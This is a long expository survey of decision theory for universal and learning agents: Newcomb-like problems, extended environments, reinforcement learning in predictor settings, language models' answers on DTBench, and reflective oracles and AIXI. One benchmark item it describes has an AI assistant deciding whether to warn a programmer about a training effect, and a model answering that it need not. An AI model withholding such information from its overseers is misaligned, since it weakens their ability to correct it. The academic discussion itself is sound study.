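Causal agents do better if they can bind themselves early enough. In "Newcomb with precommitment", the agent may first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that costs it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor takes the signature into account. After signing, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000 and taking both is worth $699,000, so one-boxing is better. Refusing the contract and taking both boxes has a causal value of $501,000, so the causal agent signs.

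Both evidential agents refuse, because they intend to take one box anyway and value refusal at $990,000. The causal agent pays $300,000 to be predicted to take one box, while the evidential agents get the same prediction for free.

The $501,000 figure assumes the same even prior about the box. Signing is better for a causal agent whenever it assigns a probability below 0.699 to the box being full. A causal agent that knows it will take both boxes, and trusts the predictor, should put that probability near 0.01. Refusing is then worth only $11,000, and the agent would pay up to $989,000 for the contract. If the predictor has already made a final forecast, signing can no longer affect the box, so the causal agent refuses. AIXI's environments can represent the contract because signing is an action that changes later percepts.

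### The parasite and the kitten

In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats. An agent holding a kitten has to decide whether to pet it. Petting is worth 1 and the illness costs 10. The agent has an even chance of being infected, and its model says that it would pet the kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. (Philosophers know an older version as the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer.)

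For an evidential agent, petting raises the probability of infection to 0.8, and not petting lowers it to 0.2:

pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

don't pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

The causal agent keeps the probability at one half, so petting the kitten is worth −4 and not petting it is worth −5, and the agent pets it. The evidential agents don't pet the kitten, but this doesn't improve their health.

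Evidentialists have a partial defence. An agent that notices its own attraction to the kitten already has the evidence that petting would provide, so it may as well pet the kitten. Soares and Fallenstein attribute this argument to the philosopher Ellery Eells and describe a case it does not cover. An AI agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks for $100 million, and explains the whole arrangement, only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the agent receives this message, paying would prove that there is no scandal and refusing would prove that there is one. The evidential agent therefore pays, although paying does not prevent a scandal. On these figures, agents that pay lose about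 $100.2 million on average, while agents that refuse lose $0.6 million.

The two evidential rules lead to different choices in the sequential version of the parasite problem. At the first step the agent may see a doctor, who removes the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. If it stays away, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten only one time in five and otherwise falls ill. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten if it met one. The action-evidential agent values staying away at −30/7 (about −4.3), so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet as a sign of health, so it values staying away at −110/31 (about −3.5) and does not see the doctor. (The paper gives the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten as 20/31 in one line, but its own sum requires 10/31, and its final calculation uses that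 figure.) The causal agent would pet any kitten it met and values staying away at −4.4, so it sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential result depends on a detail of the encoding. An agent that meets no kitten still has to make a second choice, which affects nothing and to which μ gives even odds. Conditioning on a complete plan therefore halves the weight of the history in which the agent falls ill without meeting a kitten, from 1/5 to 1/10. Without this choice, staying away is worth −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor instead. The intuitive explanation, that an agent that would not pet a kitten is probably healthy, has little to do with the calculated value.

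### Is winning the right standard?

The verdicts of the three rules, with the sequential parasite problem as Everitt and colleagues encode it, are these:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes |
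| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its agent wins, meaning that it gets the most utility. By this standard, the agent should one-box in Newcomb's problem and pet in the toxoplasmosis problem. The causal rule fails to one-box and the evidential rules fail to pet, so neither theory is correct in every case.

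Causal theorists reject the standard because they hold that the set-up rewards irrationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis argues that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty. Yet he did not think this reply should persuade one-boxers. He tried to construct a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor announces that it will reward whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. The case is contradictory, because an agent that expects a rich reward for a choice has an evidential reason to make it. An evidentialist can therefore never knowingly be in the two-boxer's position and need not accept the two-boxer's excuse, so Lewis called the result a standoff.

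The standard also requires more than comparing the average payoffs of people who choose each act. One-boxers are richer on average than two-boxers, but non-petters are also better off on average than petters, at −2 against −7, so that comparison would favor not petting. To get the verdict that Everitt and colleagues want, one has to hold the parasite fixed while the agent's choice varies, but let the prediction vary with the choice.

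Greene offers a justification for this that distinguishes two experiments, one that varies the agent's act and one that varies the decision theory the agent follows. If only the act varies, two-boxing always gains an extra $1,000. If the theory varies, the predictor responds to the change, and agents whose theory recommends one box end up richer. A parasite does not respond to the agent's decision theory, so petting does better in both experiments.

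Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns the second experiment into a formula. The measure is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed a given theory on a whole population. If agents have correct beliefs and the theory affects their utility only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and this covers the smoking lesion. In Newcomb's problem the theory may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability when everyone follows EDT. CDT then does better exactly when

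Δ < (small sum) / (large sum)

With the usual amounts, the ratio is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero, and imposing CDT makes everyone $1,000 richer. If it reads the agent's source code, Δ is close to 1 and EDT earns far more. This comparison makes the verdicts on Newcomb and toxoplasmosis consistent. It also fits AI agents well, because programmers choose an agent's decision procedure before anyone predicts what the agent will do. It does not refute Lewis, since causal theorists already distinguish a useful disposition from a rational act.

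Wells argues that wealth is a fair measure only when the agents have equal opportunities, and describes a case meant to provide them. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gains the agent nothing. A predictor has set a light, which is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin decides whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light or pay $2,000 not to.

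Suppose that the predictor never errs and the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the box must hold the cheque, and the agent gains $3,000. If it takes the box free, there is a one-in-three chance that the box holds the bill, and the expected gain is about $2,667. With the light off, the expected loss is about $3,667 if the agent pays and $4,000 if it takes the box free. An evidential agent that looks at the light will therefore pay for the box either way. Because it foresees this, it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A causal agent looks, takes the box free and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

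Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that the two agents do not face the same problem. As Weatherson (2024) explains the objection in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, each agent knows at the first stage which theory it will follow at the second, so the two have different evidence. But the agents' evidence also differs in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also undermines the original argument for one-boxing.

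Weatherson adds a game in which the agents' evidence does not differ in this way. The agent sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted the agent's strategy guesses how the coin fell. After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, EDT says "down" and one version of CDT says "up". The evidentialist's answer reveals how the coin fell, and the evidentialist averages 42 units of utility. The causal agent says "up" either way, so its answer doesn't reveal the coin. It averages 127, mostly because of a payoff of 400 that it sometimes gets after heads. If that payoff were below 60, the evidentialist would average more. Neither agent's choice would change, because the payoff doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, where the two disagree.

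Average winnings therefore measure which theory would have been best to adopt before the coin fell. Under CDT and EDT, an agent chooses based on its current situation, and Weatherson concludes that an evidentialist cannot coherently use winning as an argument against CDT. He leaves open whether defenders of a theory that does not work this way could use that argument.

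## How do learning agents fare when the environment predicts or simulates them?

Everitt and colleagues gave their agents an accurate model of each problem, but a learning agent has to work out from its rewards how its environment behaves. Most learning methods assume that those rewards depend only on what the agent has actually done. If the environment also responds to what the agent would do, or to how likely the agent is to do it, a standard learner may settle on the wrong behaviour or never settle.

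### Environments that run the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an extended environment as one that takes the agent itself as an input. An ordinary environment is a function μ(h) of the history h, so it can respond only to actions the agent has taken. An extended environment is a function μ(π, h), where π is the agent's policy, so it can run π on histories that never happened and make the next percept depend on the result. Rewinding an ordinary environment to try a second path would not be equivalent, because the agent would remember the first path.

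In the "Tempting Button" example, the agent enters a new room each turn, and one room in four has a button. Pushing the button earns 1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment copies the history, changes the latest observation to "there is a button", and runs the agent on the altered copy. The real agent gets −1 if the simulated agent pushes the button and 1 if it doesn't.

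Suppose an agent pushes with probability x, in real and simulated rooms alike. Its average reward per turn is

0.25 × (2x − 1) − 0.75 × (2x − 1) = 0.5 − x

Never pushing therefore earns 0.5 and always pushing earns −0.5, even though each push earns 2 more than not pushing and doesn't reduce later rewards. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the algorithms' scores.

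| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that tossed a coin at every button would average zero, so all four agents learned policies that do worse than chance. More experience would not have helped, because for an agent that always pushes, this extended environment is identical to an ordinary one in which pushing a button gives a reward of 1 and a room without a button gives −1 whatever the agent does there. Pushing is the best policy in that ordinary environment, so even an agent with a perfect model of it would keep pushing. To do better, the agent would have to take into account that the penalty would disappear if its own policy were different.

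Another example, "Ignore Rewards", replays the history with every past reward set to zero and checks what the agent would do next. The real agent earns 1 if its action matches the simulated one and −1 otherwise. Alexander and colleagues call this almost paradoxical. An agent might learn from its rewards to ignore rewards, but its simulated copy, which has seen only zero rewards, would have no reason to do the same.

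### Does good performance require self-reflection?

Alexander and colleagues argue that agents do better, on average, in extended environments if they consider their own hypothetical behaviour. They compare an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box, where players who look inside have an advantage. In an extended environment the agent takes the place of the box, so an agent that never considers what it would do will find many of its rewards unpredictable.

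This suggests a way to score self-reflection. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Alexander and colleagues keep the formula but take the sum over extended environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π earns in it. The sum includes only environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1.

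The new score can distinguish agents that Legg and Hutter's cannot. Suppose one agent always takes action a. A second agent does the same, except that it would take b again if it had just taken b in a certain situation. It never takes b, so this exception never applies, and the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can simulate what each agent would do after taking b in that situation, and give a reward of 1 to the agent that would return to a and 0 to the other.

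Good performance may not imply self-reflection. An agent that always takes the same action gets full marks in Ignore Rewards, because its simulated copy takes that action too. Such an agent would do badly in most other environments, which is why the argument concerns average performance across environments. But a designer could build an agent with useful hypothetical behaviour, such as never pushing buttons, without giving it the ability to examine itself. A high score requires a policy that responds well to hypothetical histories, and reflection is only one way to get such a policy.

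The measure's ranking of agents also depends on the choice of universal machine, which is an old problem. Alexander and colleagues define the measure only for computable agents, so AIXI has no score. They say it could be extended to incomputable agents by using machines with access to an oracle (a device that answers questions no program can answer).

### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also describe a simple change that can raise a standard agent's rewards in some extended environments. The "reality check" of an agent π is a modified agent that checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in the history. If so, it acts as π would. If not, it repeats the action π takes after the first percept for as long as the history contains the discrepancy. The agent's real history always passes this test, so the modified agent behaves exactly like π in every ordinary environment,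 and only simulated copies can get stuck repeating one action.

In Ignore Rewards, the simulated history contains the agent's real actions but none of its rewards. A learning agent will eventually take an action that it would not have taken without those rewards. From then on, the history is impossible for the simulated copy, which always returns the agent's first action. The environment now gives a reward of 1 for that first action and −1 for any other, a rule that an ordinary learner can easily discover.

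The experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. Alexander and colleagues describe the set-up as a game with several identical joysticks, any of which moves the cart. An extended environment determines which joystick the agent should use, and the wrong choice turns that step's reward into a penalty. In one version, the extended environment was Ignore Rewards; in the other, it simulated a copy of the agent with half its learning rate and required the agent to choose as that copy would. DQN and PPO each played 10,000 episodes of both versions, with and without the reality check, and the experiment ran ten times with different seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions. Alexander and colleagues report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

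The improvement comes from making the simulated copies predictable, so it is weak evidence that the agents came to understand themselves any better. The reality check, as defined, cannot help with the Tempting Button, because the simulated history differs from the real one only in its latest observation, and every past action is still one the agent would have taken. The copy doesn't freeze, so the agent pushes the button as often as before.

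### When the predictor knows the agent's probabilities

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments that respond to the probabilities with which an agent acts. In their example, a self-driving car tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so the test may well favour careful driving. But once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of the cars more often, and careful driving loses some of its benefits.

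Their results concern value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action (its Q-value) and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. For instance, an ε-greedy learner takes that action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another, with ε shrinking over time.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. They assume that the learner takes the highest-valued actions in the limit and that its estimates become accurate once its policy has settled. If some other action were better under the settled policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from that policy.

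In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, where x is the agent's own probability of taking one box. The full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The expected rewards are

one box: 10x

both boxes: 10x + 5

the policy as a whole: x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10, but it is not ratifiable, because taking both boxes under that policy would earn 15. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5. A value-based learner that explores forever can therefore settle only on always taking both boxes, the worst policy available.

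AIXI may learn to take one box when the game repeats and the predictor forecasts the choice itself, because it only has to take one box once to find the money. In the version Bell and colleagues study, the predictor knows only the probability of each choice. An agent that takes both boxes 99 per cent of the time will therefore nearly always find the opaque box empty on the rare occasions when it takes one. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary learning task if the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone who reads a program's source code may learn its probabilities without being able to predict each draw.

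### A learner that never settles

Bell and colleagues also show that some learners cannot converge at all. In Death in Damascus, a problem that they take from Gibbard and Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if it is in the same city as Death. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the agent's policy. Let survival be worth 10, and let x be the probability that the agent stays:

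stay in Damascus: 10(1 − x)

flee to Aleppo: 10x

the policy as a whole: 20x(1 − x)

The better city is the one the agent is less likely to choose, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one half. This is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 5. But an ε-greedy learner always favours one city. Suppose it favours Damascus and explores by fleeing to Aleppo 10 per cent of the time. Death usually goes to Damascus, so staying earns 1 on average and fleeing earns 9, and the learner comes to favour Aleppo. Death then usually goes to Aleppo, and the learner switches back to favouring Damascus. While ε is 0.1 the learner averages 1.8 a round, and as ε falls towards zero, so does its average.

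A softmax learner, whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, can randomize between the cities. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The learners reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two times in three, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when outcomes vary continuously with the policy, but learners may not reach it. In a three-action problem they constructed, softmax learners that reduce their randomness slowly almost surely fail to converge, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy.

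Failing to settle is not always worse than settling. In the Newcomb example, a learner that rarely explores and has so far taken one box values that choice at about 10. Its occasional trials of two-boxing earn about 15, which eventually raises its estimate for two-boxing above 10. The learner then switches to two-boxing, the predictor responds, and two-boxing now earns 5. Within a few rounds the estimate for two-boxing drops below 10 and the learner goes back to one box. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the learner taking one box most of the time. It does not contradict the theorem, because the learner's policy never converges.

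A more direct remedy is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent can consider a set of possible worlds without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. With $1 in the transparent box, and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expected one-boxing, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 0.55. EDT has the same threshold for these payoffs, so the result does not distinguish the two approaches. The agent also learned nothing in this test, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

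### What language models answer

Researchers can ask language models about these problems in words. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench, a set of Newcomb-like questions, and found that more capable models tended to favour EDT over CDT. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions. 407 have objectively correct answers and test capability, while the other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes one of the capability questions, in which Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and the model must decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. One of the attitude questions is about what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy.

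Models now answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 98 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where random guessing would score 40 per cent. Capability scores still correlate with a preference for EDT's answers, at about 0.8 across all tested models. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's, and nobody has established the cause.

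A model can prefer EDT's answers without preferring EDT, because updateless decision theory and its close relative, functional decision theory, give the same answers to most of the questions. When researchers asked which theory was correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Some questions also measure other things. In an example given by Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more like CDT than EDT, and the model being tested must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, although one could easily say no without accepting CDT.

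The prompt's wording also affects the choice. In an informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. This is hard to reconcile with the unanimous support in its answers for functional decision theory, which recommends taking one box.

Training can also change the answers. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned nothing, while a lone defector earned 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers scored each sampled response against the others in its group and reinforced those that did better than average. If a fraction c of the group cooperates, then

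cooperating: 2c − 1

defecting: 2c

the group's average: c

Defectors always do better than the average, and reinforcing defection lowers that average. Bell and colleagues' Newcomb example has the same structure, though their theorem does not cover this training method, which adjusts the policy directly. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way.

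These answers are weak evidence about universal agents. A language model is trained on much of the debate about Newcomb's problem, and later training shapes which side its answers favor. A high capability score shows that the model can work out what follows from a described situation, or what each theory recommends, but AIXI does not use either theory to choose its actions. If someone gave AIXI the questionnaire, each answer would be an action, and AIXI would give whichever answer it expected the questioner to reward.

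## Can a universal agent's model of the world include the agent itself?

AIXI's model of the world cannot include AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its prior. Reflective AIXI, a variant, removes this obstacle with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which predicts programs that may call the same device. The variant's hypotheses can contain exact copies of the agent and other agents just as powerful, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

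### Why AIXI is missing from its own prior

Suppose a program predicts a sequence of bits by assigning a probability to each possible next bit. Another program can run this predictor at every step and output whichever bit has the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never assigns more than 1/2 to the actual next bit. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does learn them all, so it is not computable. AIXI plans with a version of the same prior and is also incomputable.

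Incomputability comes in degrees. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that the answers converge to the correct one, even if nobody can tell how close the current answer is. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to guide practical research. They prove that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit computable when its lifetime is infinite.

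One obstacle to limit computability is a possible tie between actions. If left and right have exactly the same expected reward, a program that approximates both values may forever alternate between ranking left first and ranking right first, so its choice never settles even though its estimates converge. The other obstacle is that Hutter's formula for an infinite lifetime assumes that the environment will never stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter get a limit-computable agent by changing that formula and accepting any action whose value is within a small ε of the best. This agent is still incomputable, so AIXI's prior does not contain it either.

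If two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment, and neither has the true environment in its prior. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents typically work well only when the true environment is among their hypotheses.

### Two agents that try to outwit each other

Giving both agents more computing power doesn't solve the problem. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and know each other's source code. Suppose that each can work out what the other will do. If the matcher plays heads, the mismatcher foresees this and plays tails. But then the matcher foresees tails and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption.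 Assuming that the matcher plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way.

Two programs also can't predict each other by simulation, because each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever choose. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would let a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that also has a halting oracle.

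Learning agents face the same difficulty. An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players use. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if the players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors and choose optimally by their own beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Without a grain of truth, updating only shifts probability among false hypotheses, and nothing guarantees that any of them will predict the other players well.

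*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily a player's best strategy can fall outside the set of strategies it thinks its opponent might use. Its example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a set of strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes its opponent uses one of these strategies, its own best strategy is also in the set, so two such players can have correct beliefs about each other. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that set. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, solving it took 22 years.

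### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

Fallenstein and colleagues replace the halting oracle with an oracle that may answer some questions at random. A query to their reflective oracle O consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when M itself can call O. The oracle follows three rules:

if P(M outputs 1) > p, then O answers 1

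if P(M outputs 1) < p, then O answers 0

if P(M outputs 1) = p, then O may answer 0 or 1, with any probabilities

Consider a program L that sends the oracle the query (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. (Programs can refer to their own source code, by Kleene's recursion theorem.) Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, but then L would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, but then L would always output 1. So q must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which equals the threshold in the query, so the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

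Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys these rules for all programs at once. Their proof treats an oracle as an infinite table that lists the probability of answering 1 for each query. Any such table determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers are correct. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one table gives correct answers about the behaviour it produces. The proof requires the freedom at the threshold, because without it no table would work for L.

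The full definition also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5. Between these values it may give any answer. In effect, it treats the program as if it always stopped and divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. The oracle's answers therefore don't reveal whether a program stops, and Leike and colleagues prove that nobody can use a reflective oracle as a halting oracle.

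### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent with two actions, 1 and 0, can choose the better one with a single query. Let u(1) and u(0) be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes down a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and takes whichever action the oracle gives in answer to (E, 1/2). This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent never runs E, so it cannot get stuck in an endless simulation, even if E refers to an opponent who is reasoning about the agent.

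In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let x be the probability that the matcher plays heads and y the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher's expected payoff is y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability y. The mismatcher's expected payoff is 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so its E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

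If y were above 1/2, the oracle would make the matcher always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, so y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails and the mismatcher always heads, so y would be 1. So y must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives x = 1/2. Each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

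Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this type always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game arises under some reflective oracle. Their agents follow causal decision theory. To evaluate an action, an agent calculates what would happen if that action replaced its output while the rest of the world stayed the same.

With the oracle, an agent can represent a predictor that runs the agent's own algorithm, which AIXI could not do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent's program with the same oracle, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. Replacing the agent's output does not change the copy's output, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more however likely the copy is to take one box, and the oracle's answer is always to take both boxes. The copy does the same, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A causal agent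 therefore takes both boxes even with a correct model of the predictor. It would take one box if the calculation replaced both outputs together, but that would no longer be causal decision theory.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) apply the oracle to learning in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Each hypothesis in their version of Solomonoff induction is a program that reads the bits so far, may flip coins and call the oracle, and outputs the next bit. Some of these programs may run forever, so they replace each one with a program that always stops.

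The replacement program queries the oracle on whether the original outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it raises the threshold to 3/4 if the answer was 1, or lowers it to 1/4 if the answer was 0, and repeats the procedure, halving the adjustment each time. If the original outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle's answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.3. The coin picks the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so the replacement outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. It needs two coin flips on average.

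To predict the next bit, reflective Solomonoff induction draws a program at random. It keeps the program with a probability equal to the program's chance of producing the bits observed so far, and otherwise draws again. Once it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. These steps need only coin flips and calls to the oracle, so reflective Solomonoff induction is one of its own hypotheses.

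According to Fallenstein and colleagues, the predictions of reflective Solomonoff induction converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate. One such environment outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. This strategy would defeat any computable predictor, but here the oracle makes both bits equally likely, so a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

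Reflective AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward under a mixture of all environments that programs with access to a reflective oracle can compute. Some of these environments contain other reflective AIXIs. Like AIXI, it treats its own next action as an input from outside the environment, even when its world model contains a program identical to itself.

### A solution to the grain-of-truth problem

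Leike and colleagues prove that this set of environments has the required property. The Bayesian mixture over the set belongs to the set, and a program with the oracle can compute the best policy for that mixture. So if several such agents play a computable game, each agent's hypotheses include its own environment, which consists of the game and the other players.

They also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all queries in order. At stage k, it has provisional answers to the first k queries, each rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs each program for k steps to check that these answers don't violate the conditions for a reflective oracle, then adds another query and increases the precision. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each answer needs only finitely many such changes, so the table converges to a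 reflective oracle, although nobody can tell when the last change has been made.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because of this result. It gives reflective AIXI a randomised algorithm whose answers improve the longer it runs. No one has shown as good a computability result for AIXI without the margin ε.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that the agents will learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give an example with repeated matching pennies, in which neither player knows what game it is playing. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three, although each player could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. If both players have dogmatic priors, so that each expects zero reward forever after any deviation, they can stay in these patterns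 permanently and never approach an equilibrium.

Agents that use Thompson sampling do converge, because they act on a randomly drawn hypothesis and regularly draw a new one, which keeps them exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any computable multi-agent environment and for every ε > 0, the probability that such an agent's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the game, or even that other agents exist.

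This theorem is weaker than it may seem. The agents typically don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise. The theorem also compares an agent's prospects only with the best still possible from its current position, so an agent that has ruined itself by exploring may satisfy the condition because no policy could improve its situation. Finally, an equilibrium doesn't have to be good for the players, as mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows.

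### Known games, and the assumption of a shared oracle

Leike and colleagues' theorem already covers computable extensive-form games, in which players move over time and may have different information. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, improve the proofs by extending reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs and by giving actions and percepts separate types. They also correct the earlier work, which they say did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game and are ordinary Bayesians who don't explore for its own sake. They construct a strategy that acts as a prior over all strategies computable with the oracle. If each player uses it to predict the others in a computable infinitely repeated game, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

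The result of Wyeth and colleagues has to avoid several impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that players fail to converge if someone adds a small random real number to their payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal value, and such a change almost certainly breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of environments is countable, so it excludes such arbitrary changes. The oracle can also create exact ties, because its treatment of programs that never stop affects the value of each action. The reply is valid, but it makes the players' randomness depend on their actions having exactly equal value, which is hard to expect for agents outside the model.

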